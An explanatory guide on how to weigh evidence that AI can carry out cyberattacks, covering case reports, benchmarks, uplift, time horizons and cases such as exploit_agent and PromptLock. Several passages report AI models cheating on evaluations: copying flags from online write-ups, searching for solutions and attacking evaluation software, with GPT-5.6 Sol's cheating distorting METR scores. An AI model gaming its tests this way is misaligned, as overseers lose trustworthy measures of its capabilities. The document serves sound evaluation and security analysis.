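# How to judge the evidence that AI can carry out cyberattacks

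## Claims about AI hacking and the three kinds of evidence for them

A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, usually to steal or destroy information. Attackers have long used software for part of the work. In the last few years they have also begun using general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and there is now public debate about how much these models can do on their own. An AI company may announce that its newest model found hundreds of flaws in well-defended software, a security firm may describe malware that queries a language model while it runs, and a university team may publish a success rate on a set of hacking puzzles. These reports support different conclusions, so a reader who treats them alike will trust some too much and others too little.

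### The steps of an intrusion

An intrusion is a cyberattack in which someone gets inside a network and works there. For example, an attacker might want the customer database of a mid-sized company. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, which means finding out which of the company's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works at the company. The next stage is initial access, when the attacker gets into a first machine. The attacker may log in with a stolen password or exploit a vulnerability, which is a weakness in software that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. The first machine seldom holds the database, so the attacker looks around, collects more passwords, gains higher permissions and moves from machine to machine, a stage that analysts call lateral movement. On reaching the database, the attacker copies it and sends the copy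 out of the network, which is called exfiltration. Some attackers want to do damage instead, and finish by encrypting or wiping the victim's systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the whole sequence the cyberattack chain. Real attackers go back to earlier stages, and many leave themselves a way to return to the network.

A model cannot do any of this alone, because it only takes in text and produces text. It needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a model that runs in a loop inside a scaffold, using the tools and acting on the results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. At each step the model writes a response, which usually triggers a tool such as a command line or a web search. The tool's output, including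 any error messages, becomes input for the next step. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

In the example above, the model writes a command that scans the company's internet addresses, and the scaffold runs it. The output lists an outdated web server, so the model writes a command to test that server for a known flaw. An agent might continue this way until it reaches the database. A human attacker might instead use the model only for the scan and do everything else by hand. Headlines about "AI hacking" cover both situations. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that most evaluations still tested isolated skills instead of a full attack.

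### Three kinds of evidence

A repeatable test is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators can run again on the same model or on another. Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, which the solver completes by finding a hidden string, the "flag", in a vulnerable system. Academics build many of these tests, and AI companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run them on new models. Although no repeatable test includes a real victim, the evaluator knows which model ran, with which tools and under which limits, and can see every step it took. The evaluator can also run the test twenty times, whereas a real attack happens once. Through repeated runs, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open test from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, showed that current systems complete a fair share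 of realistic attack tasks but vary a great deal from one run to the next.

A threat report is an account of attackers' activity published by a security firm, an AI company or a government body. A case report is a threat report, or part of one, about a single attack or attacker. The evidence in a case report depends on who wrote it. A security firm called in after a break-in has the victim's system logs and any malware the intruder left behind. An AI company has provider logs, which are its own records of how an account used its model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a case report based on provider logs.

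*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* explains why evidence from only the AI provider or only the victim is incomplete. Provider logs are the most detailed source on how attackers use AI, but the provider sees nothing when attackers run a model on their own machines, and only a fragment when they spread the work over several companies' models. An investigator on the victim's side can see the damage but has to infer the use of AI from clues, such as actions too fast for a human or malware like LAMEHUG, which queries a language model during an attack. Google's threat intelligence team has both kinds of evidence in some cases and compares them. Even then, nobody controlled the conditions, so a case report can rarely show how often the same method failed elsewhere or how the attacker would have done without the model.

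A red-team exercise falls between a case report and a repeatable test. Evaluators try to make a model attack a realistic target, usually one that they built for the purpose and keep private. (AI companies also use "red-teaming" to mean searching for prompts that make a model misbehave.) Government institutes and AI companies run most of these exercises, sometimes with outside security firms. The evaluators control the model and the scaffold, as in a repeatable test, and they can watch a long attack as it happens, which a case report would have to reconstruct afterwards. But outsiders cannot rerun an exercise on a private target, and the target is still not a working company. Many exercises take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that serves as a target. Publishing a range with a scoring rule, as *AgentCyberRange* does, makes it a repeatable test.

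Other material is relevant even though it doesn't show that an attack took place. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists defenders' use of AI to find flaws in real software, free attack tools that anyone can study, and discussion on underground forums. Defenders' findings are informative because attackers need the same skill, but defenders work within a narrower scope and often face no one trying to stop them. Forum discussion is weaker evidence because much of it is uninformed and capable attackers rarely take part.

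### Indicators of compromise and ATT&CK

Security analysts look for two things in a case report before they give it much weight. The first is a list of indicators of compromise (IOCs), technical traces that let others look for the same attacker. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) gives the common types: the hash of a malicious file (a short code computed from its contents), the address of a server that the attacker controls, a domain name, and a characteristic tool. A company that receives such a list can block the addresses at once and search its old logs for break-ins it missed months ago. British officials and industry investigators circulated a list for the group APT33 with just nine file hashes and email subject lines, five server addresses and seven domain names.

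Other firms can also look for the same traces in their own networks, which is the closest a case report comes to replication. If they find them, the claim no longer depends on one publisher's word. Some traces stop being useful sooner than others. An attacker can change a file's hash in minutes by recompiling the code, while changing working methods may require planning a new kind of attack. Paine and colleagues rank the types of trace in a "pyramid of pain" by how much trouble each change gives the attacker, with hashes at the bottom and methods at the top.

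Indicators may exist even when a public report omits them, because firms often share them privately under rules about who may see them. After a security researcher complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators, the company replied that it had shared them with selected partners, according to CyberScoop. An indicator such as a server address can help confirm that an intrusion took place and connect it to others, but it seldom shows whether a person or a model typed the commands.

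Second, analysts look for a description in terms of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. *MITRE ATT&CK®* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains its two main levels. A tactic is a goal an attacker has at some point in an intrusion, and a technique is a way of reaching it. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. MITRE now lists 15 tactics, which include all the steps of the example above. Every technique has a number. For example, T1046 is "Network Service Discovery", the search for services running on machines in a network.

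The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) urges defenders to use the catalogue because it gives them a common language. A company that wants to know whether its alarms would have gone off can use a catalogue number such as T1046, but not a description such as "The AI conducted sophisticated internal operations". Analysts can also use the numbers to compare two reports by different firms and see at which steps a model did the work.

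Mapping an attack to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of techniques organises the existing evidence but doesn't add to it. MITRE's entry for the campaign that Anthropic described cites the same single reference for every technique. The catalogue draws largely on publicly reported incidents, and Strom and colleagues point out that victims and investigators never disclose the vast majority of incidents. They also advise against identifying an attacker from techniques alone, since many groups use the same ones.

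### Internal and external validity

Readers can judge all three kinds of evidence by their internal and external validity. A result has internal validity if the cause the author credits really produced it. It has external validity if it would also hold for another target, another attacker, or a network with people guarding it. Kirgis and colleagues take the distinction from a 1963 work by Campbell and Stanley and apply it to tests of AI agents.

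Capture-the-flag tasks show how internal validity can fail. The scoring rule checks only whether the agent submitted the right string, called the flag. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Hamin and Edelman describe a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5 found a write-up of the challenge on the internet and submitted the flag it contained. The test counted this as a successful hack even though no hack had taken place.

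In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models get the flag without hacking the target. They collected 1,435 attempts by six recent models at 240 challenges. Two AI judges searched the record of each attempt for an action that exploited the target before the flag appeared. The researchers verified such an action for 62 to 87% of the flags, depending on the set of challenges. The other flags did not all come from cheating. Of 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning, human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 without an observation to support them and had recalled only nine from training. Security experts who rechecked a sample of 92 attempts agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that no exploit had occurred. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but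 the effect is large enough to matter. Counting only verified attacks lowered every model's score by 17 to 23% and changed the models' ranking.

Scores can also be too low. Kirgis and colleagues found tests that counted a model's refusal to attempt a task as a failure, and others in which the agent lacked a tool it needed. Case reports raise a similar question about whether the model caused the break-in. If an intruder used a model throughout but got in with a password bought from another criminal, the model did not cause it.

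*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests external validity by directly comparing attacks on undefended and defended networks. AI agents attacked a variety of simulated networks and succeeded 41 to 100% of the time when nobody defended the networks. When the researchers added AI agents as defenders, success fell to between 0 and 55%. The higher figures were a sound measurement of attacks on undefended networks, but they did not carry over to defended ones. AISI states the same limit for its own ranges, which have no active defenders. The lower figures also do not transfer directly to a company with a human security team, which may do better or worse than the AI defenders did.

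Whether a flaw is internal or external can depend on how the author words the claim. Suppose an agent runs out of its token budget, the limit on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, halfway through an attack. The flaw is internal if the author claims to have measured the model's hacking ability, because the measurement is wrong. It is external if the author claims only to have measured this model with this scaffold and budget, because the result is correct but is weak evidence of what an attacker with more money could do.

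### Why the standard of evidence matters

People often act quickly on these claims. Companies use them to decide which flaws to patch first and what to train their staff against. AISI tracks how fast AI hacking skill is improving to help governments prepare, and works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. Some AI companies offer certain products only to vetted organisations, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with tight limits on help with hacking. Such limits can also affect defenders, who make much the same requests as attackers when they search for vulnerabilities, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly aggressive safeguards can hamper defenders. Exaggerated claims can therefore weaken security by prompting excessive limits, and missed warnings can weaken it too.

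Most publishers also have a stake in how readers take their claims. An AI company advertises its model's power when it reports a dangerous skill, and its own vigilance when it reports catching a criminal. Security firms sell protection against the threats they describe. A government institute's budget depends partly on the importance of the danger it studies, and academics gain attention from striking numbers. When Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found hundreds of vulnerabilities, observers argued about the company's motives, how serious the flaws were, and whether smaller models could have found them too.

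The same interests also keep evidence private. AI companies publish from their provider logs when it suits them, and victims often prefer to say nothing. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department figure that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. A reader can ask which parts of a claim someone outside the company could check, and whether anyone has. This is more useful than discounting every interested party, since the company with the most to gain from a claim is often the only one that holds the logs.

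## Breaking a headline into claims that can be checked

A headline about AI hacking usually combines several claims, and there may be good evidence for one and none for another. Judging it starts with listing the claims separately. For example, the news site CyberScoop published *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, November 2026). That headline contains five claims: an AI attack system exists, someone ran it against a real target, no human did any of the work, nothing like it had happened before, and the people behind it spoke Russian. Many readers will infer three more: the attack succeeded, AI models can now do this kind of thing in general, and the hackers achieved more than they would have without AI.

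### Eight types of claim

Each of these eight claims is of a different type and needs different evidence.

| Type | What the claim asserts | Evidence that would support it | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can do a given task | A logged run in which the model does the task, and which others can repeat | Repeated failures by the model, with good tools and a generous token budget |
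| Existence | Someone built a given tool | A copy of the tool that independent analysts have examined | An analysis showing that the file does something else |
| Use | Someone ran the tool against a real target | Traces of the tool in a victim's logs | Proof that the supposed victim was a test machine |
| Success | The attack reached a stated goal | A victim's record of the break-in or theft, matched to the tool's activity | Logs in which the exploit fails, or the intruder gets in another way |
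| Autonomy | AI did a stated share of the work | Complete logs of the agent's steps and of every human instruction | Human decisions or repairs at a stage that the claim covers |
| Uplift | The attacker achieved more than the same attacker would have without AI | A comparison of similar people working with and without AI | Equal results in a comparison large enough to detect a difference |
| Novelty | Nothing of the kind happened earlier | A search of earlier cases, using a fixed definition | One earlier case that fits the definition |
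| Authorship | A particular person, group or state built or ran the tool | Several independent links between the tool and that party | Proof that someone else built or ran it |

A claim can lack support without being false. If no outsider has seen the victim's logs, a claim that an attack succeeded is unproven, but refuting it would require a log showing that the attack failed.

Capability is often the easiest claim to support, because one genuine success shows that a model can do a task at all. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) describes agents writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, for QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. On one hard task, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded by chaining seven function calls. The run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 including the other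 agents Heelan ran in parallel. Heelan cautioned that the programs that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5.2 could attack QuickJS, but it doesn't show whether the model could attack a browser or whether any criminal has tried.

It is easy to mistake evidence that an exploit exists for evidence that it was used. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had developed. A zero-day exploit targets a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thought that its discovery "may have prevented that from happening". The announcement is evidence that the exploit existed, but not that it harmed anyone.

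Some exploits do not work. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the release of patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Otto reported that most did not work and were probably written by AI. Counting those files as attacks, or even as working exploits, would greatly inflate the total.

A success claim should state what the attacker achieved and how often, which is far more informative than saying that an attack "worked". The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) reports at least 440 compromised installations of PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, and investigators can check that number. The number of organisations affected may be lower, since one organisation may run several installations, and a compromised print server gives the attacker only a first foothold.

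A claim that AI acted autonomously is vague unless it specifies which stages of the attack it covers. A share of the work can mean a share of the commands, the hours or the decisions. Someone who picks a target and leaves an agent to type 500 commands has still made the most important decision. Work done beforehand matters too. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The attacker gave it a simple prompt and prepared instruction files that served as playbooks. Even if nobody touched the keyboard during that time, whoever prepared the playbooks had already decided part of the method.

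Authorship covers both the builder of a tool and the person who runs it, who are often different people. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) lists several open-source frameworks that attackers now run, such as CAIRN and PentAGI. Their developers made them for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. An investigator who finds PentAGI in a victim's network therefore learns little about who was using it.

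### Uplift and the missing comparison

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve without it. Take a measurable outcome, such as the number of networks that an attacker enters in a week. If Y₁ is the number with AI and Y₀ the number without it, then

uplift = Y₁ − Y₀.

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would have achieved without it. Investigators can observe only one of these results, because in any given week the attacker either uses AI or does not. Suppose an attacker with AI enters 30 networks. The uplift is 2 if the same attacker would have entered 28 with ordinary scripts, and 30 if the attacker would have entered none. The victims' logs and the AI company's logs would be identical in both cases, so investigators cannot measure uplift from a single case, however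 well they document it.

A case report can easily suggest uplift anyway, as ITPro's account of the six-hour theft does. It says AI let the attacker work at a speed and scale usually associated with larger, better-resourced groups, but this compares the attacker with other groups. Measuring the uplift requires knowing what this attacker could have done without AI, using the scripts that criminals already use to collect passwords in bulk. An investigator could roughly estimate Y₀ from the attacker's earlier campaigns, although the attacker's skills and targets may have changed since then.

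Researchers can get a better estimate by taking volunteers of similar skill, giving AI to a randomly chosen half, and setting everyone the same task. Suppose 12 of 20 people succeed with AI and 7 of 20 without it. The estimated average uplift is 60% minus 35%, or 25 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +55 points, so the result does not rule out an uplift of zero. The average can also hide large differences between people. Beginners may gain a great deal and experts almost nothing, or the other way round.

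Anyone who claims uplift should also say what they are comparing the model with. An attacker may do far better with a new model than with no AI, yet hardly better than with a free model they could download today. A company deciding whether to release the new model needs the comparison with the free one.

### The exploit_agent report

Otto's headline was about *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report that Google's Threat Intelligence Group published on 16 November 2026. According to its central sentence, which Otto quotes, attackers had for the first time fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". Google also published a shorter announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), on a page that promotes its own AI security product.

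News sites worded the finding differently. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) stayed close to Google's sentence. Arghire's headline, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026), mentioned use against real targets. Otto's article went furthest, describing in its opening sentence an attack with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion".

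The system, called exploit_agent, takes advantage of the delay between the release of a software patch and its installation. Once a patch is out, anyone can compare the new code with the old. If the new version adds a check on the names of uploaded files, for instance, the old version probably let an outsider upload something harmful. Every site that has not installed the patch is still open to that attack. In exploit_agent, several AI models together compare versions of popular web applications, infer the flaw, draft an exploit and run it. "Vulnerability discovery" here means working out a flaw that the software's maker has already found and fixed. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the patch shows where to look.

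**What Google found.** Google's analysts found a staging server, a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen files, that the operator had left open to the internet. It held the exploit_agent framework, with connections to several commercial and locally run AI models. It also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a network from inside and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder send commands to a hacked web server. One script removed webshells that rival attackers had planted. Markovic reported that a comment in a configuration file labelled the keys for the AI models "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". The discovery is strong evidence for the claim that the tool exists, since Google had the tool itself. The word "pilot" suggests the operator considered it a trial.

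Google inferred from data about the victims that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, so the operator was almost certainly attacking real organisations. It is less clear what exploit_agent contributed. It could have carried out the break-ins that produced the stolen data, but the operator could also have taken the data by hand with the other scripts on the server, or before the pilot began.

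Google does claim that the system got in. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) quotes Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, calling it the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate the whole process, from finding the flaw to exploiting it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". But *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked with the system. The evidence would be much stronger if Google published one pair of matching log entries, with exploit_agent's log showing an exploit sent to a certain address and that victim's log showing the same exploit arriving and working. Without a published match, the only evidence of success is Google's own statement. It deserves some trust because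 Google had the server and has experienced investigators, but an outsider cannot check it.

Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more careful when Information Age asked him about the report. He described a system "set up to" go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in" without a person directing each step. Both phrases fit what was on the server, and neither implies that a break-in succeeded.

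**What "no human in the loop" covers.** Google's sentence is about discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists attacking a public web application as a single technique, T1190, under the tactic of initial access. An intruder still has to carry out later stages such as lateral movement and exfiltration. The server contained scripts for some of these, but Markovic and Riley list them alongside exploit_agent, and neither reports that the AI launched them. Otto's "at any stage of the intrusion" is therefore a much larger claim than Google's.

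Even for the narrower claim, the framework's design is better evidence than its name. The code could launch an attack without asking for permission, but the operator may still have stepped in when a pilot run broke down. Only a full record of the runs would show how often the operator restarted the system, corrected an exploit or picked the next target.

**How fast it was.** A system like this is dangerous mainly because it might produce an exploit before companies have installed the patch. Neither Otto nor Matthews says how long exploit_agent took to get from a patch to an exploit. The times in the coverage come from other cases, so they show that exploits can be written quickly with AI, but not how quickly exploit_agent wrote them. Riley reported that researchers and the security firm Huntress used language models to write working exploits within a day of two PaperCut flaws becoming public,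 and that attackers who probably also used AI began a large campaign four days after disclosure.

**Whether it was the first.** In September 2026, Google had not observed a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack in the wild, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. On that basis, Vanderlee's wording, the first example "that we identified", is accurate, but this may not have been the first such attack anywhere. Google found exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed, and a more careful operator could have run a similar system months earlier without anyone noticing.

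Otto mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, apparently without aiming at specific targets. That could count as an earlier automated cyberattack, depending on whether the definition requires a human attacker who wanted a break-in.

**Who was behind it, and what AI added.** Google named no group or state, and the description "Russian-speaking" is based on the language of comments in the code. Google's report also mentions the "low barrier to entry" of such frameworks, which implies that they help unskilled attackers most. Supporting that claim would require comparing unskilled attackers with and without the tool, which can't be done with data from one operator's server.

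A headline supported by the evidence might read "Google finds AI system built to turn patches into attacks, says it broke into organisations". This is still a good reason for companies to install patches faster, because a system that automates only the first break-in shortens the time they have to do so, but it is a poor reason to believe that AI can now run an entire intrusion alone.

### PromptLock

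In 2025, some readers mistakenly took the existence of a piece of malware as proof of other claims about it. That August, the security firm ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). It had found the samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to scan. The malware sent prompts to a freely downloadable OpenAI model, which wrote scripts to search, copy and encrypt files. ESET added that PromptLock looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, and that it had not seen the malware in real attacks.

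New York University's engineering school then explained that its researchers had written PromptLock. They had built it, under the name Ransomware 3.0, as a prototype for a study and uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. The files contained nothing to show that they came from a university. ESET updated its announcement but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

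ESET's technical description was sound, and other analysts could confirm it by examining the same files. The university's tests also supported a claim about capability, because the prototype carried out the main phases of a ransomware attack in simulated environments. But no criminal had written the program, and it had no victims. Only evidence about where the files came from could show this, because a criminal or a laboratory could have written the same code.

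## Judging repeatable tests of hacking skill

Repeatable tests are best suited to claims about capability. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks. That score depends on the model and on which tasks AISI chose, what tools the model had, how much text it could use and how many times AISI ran it. A reader needs these details before comparing the score with any other.

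### How a test is built

The evaluator first chooses or writes the tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a private suite of 96 "narrow" tasks, which test specific skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Of those 70, 18 suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in security, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. An average over all 70 therefore depends mostly on the easier tasks, so a separate score for each level is more informative.

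A program usually scores these tests by checking whether the agent submitted the right flag. CyberGym, a public test, has 1,507 tasks, each based on a known vulnerability in open-source software. To pass a task, the agent instead has to write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one, which a lucky guess will rarely do.

The evaluator then puts the model in a scaffold and sets a token budget. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a scaffold for long attempts needs a way to condense earlier work.

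A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the evaluator repeats each task. AISI averaged five runs for Mythos Preview.

Many evaluators also want a human baseline, which shows how hard the tasks are for people. The best method is to time experts on the same tasks, but this is expensive, and the times can be skewed or missing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines the baselines of METR, a non-profit that measures AI skill at software tasks. METR typically had about four engineers attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. This average leaves out people who gave up, which can make a hard task look shorter than it is. For 29% of its 228 tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

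### Who can run the test again

Anyone can run some repeatable tests, while others can be run only by the evaluator who built them. Outsiders can fully check a result when the tasks are public and the model is available. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are especially useful because the developer cannot change or withdraw them later. The published result also has to include the scaffold and settings, or a second team may get a different score without knowing why.

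When tasks are private, only the evaluator that holds them can rerun the test. AISI can give its suite to each new model and compare the results, but an outsider cannot check whether a task is broken or the scoring is too lenient. A second evaluator with different private tasks can partly make up for this. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security firm Irregular each ran their own tasks with unusually large budgets, and both found that recent models kept solving more tasks as the budgets grew. Neither reran the other's test, but a quirk in one set of tasks is unlikely to explain a result that both found.

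A result is hardest to check when the model is restricted or has changed. Few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview when AISI tested it. AISI later received a newer saved version of the model under the same name. This version completed a simulated network attack called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier one. A team that obtains "Mythos Preview" today may therefore be testing a different version from the one AISI first tested, so a report should give the exact version and the date.

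Access can come with conditions too. OpenAI gave METR (2026) early access to its model GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version called "railfree" and the model's raw reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. METR disclosed this, and the post criticizes the model's behavior, but readers cannot tell what the review changed.

### Time horizons

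A success rate of 60% on one test may show more skill than 90% on an easier one. A time horizon instead expresses the result as the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The time the model takes does not count.

To calculate it, METR's original method assumes that the probability of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises:

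ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is the model's skill, and β is how sharply success drops each time the tasks double in length. The evaluator estimates both from the model's results on all the tasks, then finds the t at which p equals the chosen success rate. The left side is 0 at a 50% success rate and about 1.39 at 80%, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If β is 0.7, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour.

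AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, applies the method to hacking, using an 80% success threshold and a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in its test suite. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of how long the rest would take.

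AISI then fitted an exponential curve to the best models at each date. In November 2025 it had estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, a 2.8-fold increase per year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a 5.9-fold increase per year.

The curve includes so few models that one unusual model could distort it. AISI checked this by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range understates the full uncertainty because every version of the curve uses the same tasks and human completion times. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people had been timed on those.

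The two newest models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did far better than the trend predicted, but AISI could not say how much better. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite cannot show where these models would begin to fail.

Lyptus Research, a small Australian non-profit, made a separate estimate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and is roughly three hours for the best models. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, the study covers public benchmarks including CyberGym and CVEBench, and ten security professionals calibrated the human times.

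| | AISI | Lyptus Research |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Token budget | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Tasks | Private suite | 291 tasks, with public data |
| Human times | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | Study with ten professionals |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 5.7 months since 2024 |

Both studies found that the horizon doubles within months, and their agreement is some evidence for that trend because they used different tasks. Their horizons in hours can't be compared directly, since a 50% horizon can be several times as long as an 80% horizon for the same model. The different tasks and starting dates could explain the gap between the doubling times of 4.7 and 5.7 months, so the gap doesn't show that either team made a mistake.

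Even horizons from the same researcher can be hard to compare. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) looks back on the study that preceded the Lyptus work. That study, from June 2025, estimated the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes, with one attempt per task. The Lyptus estimate of about three hours includes a model released only eight months later. If the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months, it would have grown from six minutes to about 16 in that time, so changes in method probably explain most of the increase.

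A larger token budget alone can raise a model's result as much as months of progress. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the best models would take about ten months to improve that much.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, shows that the token budget also affects the trend. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents…* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. These figures cover only a year of models, including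 the ones that broke the earlier trend, so they aren't directly comparable with the 4.7-month doubling time. AISI had posted no newer time-horizon study by late October 2026.

A doubling in task length may also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on software tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that METR's horizons had grown exponentially. For hacking tasks, difficulty may level off over a different range of lengths, or not at all.

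### Errors that make scores too high

Data contamination means that a model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. Public tests are most at risk. CyberGym, for instance, uses old vulnerabilities whose descriptions and fixes are publicly available. An evaluator can check for contamination by comparing the model's scores on tasks published before and after its training data ended. If a model solves 60% of the older tasks and 35% of equally hard newer ones, memorization probably explains some of the difference. Milner and colleagues found few flags that models had memorized, but a model may have memorized how to solve a task without memorizing its flag.

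Models also sometimes try to cheat during the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers actions outside a task's scope or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the evaluation software. An automated monitor searched the record of each run for such attempts. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

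Many of these attempts to cheat failed. AISI reviews the records by hand before publishing scores, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating remains in its published results. Asking the models is not enough to replace this review, because when AISI asked them about their conduct, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how cheating is scored. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model's 50% horizon on software tasks was about 11.3 hours, as R&D World reported. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, a difference that a headline with only one figure would have hidden. METR did not regard any of the figures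 as a robust measurement.

Work left over from an earlier attempt can also help a model. Researchers at the think tank RAND saw one AI model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, describe this as a danger for real victims who only partly clean up after a break-in. In a test, the evaluator therefore has to restore the target before every run.

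A faulty grader may accept output that only looks like a successful exploit, or reject a real exploit because the agent wrote the answer in an unexpected format. A simple check is to run the grader on a known solution and on an empty answer before testing any model.

### Errors that make scores too low

A small token budget stops an agent before it has finished, so a test can understate the agent's skill. In the joint work with Irregular, AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a small budget can also make the progress between models look smaller than it is.

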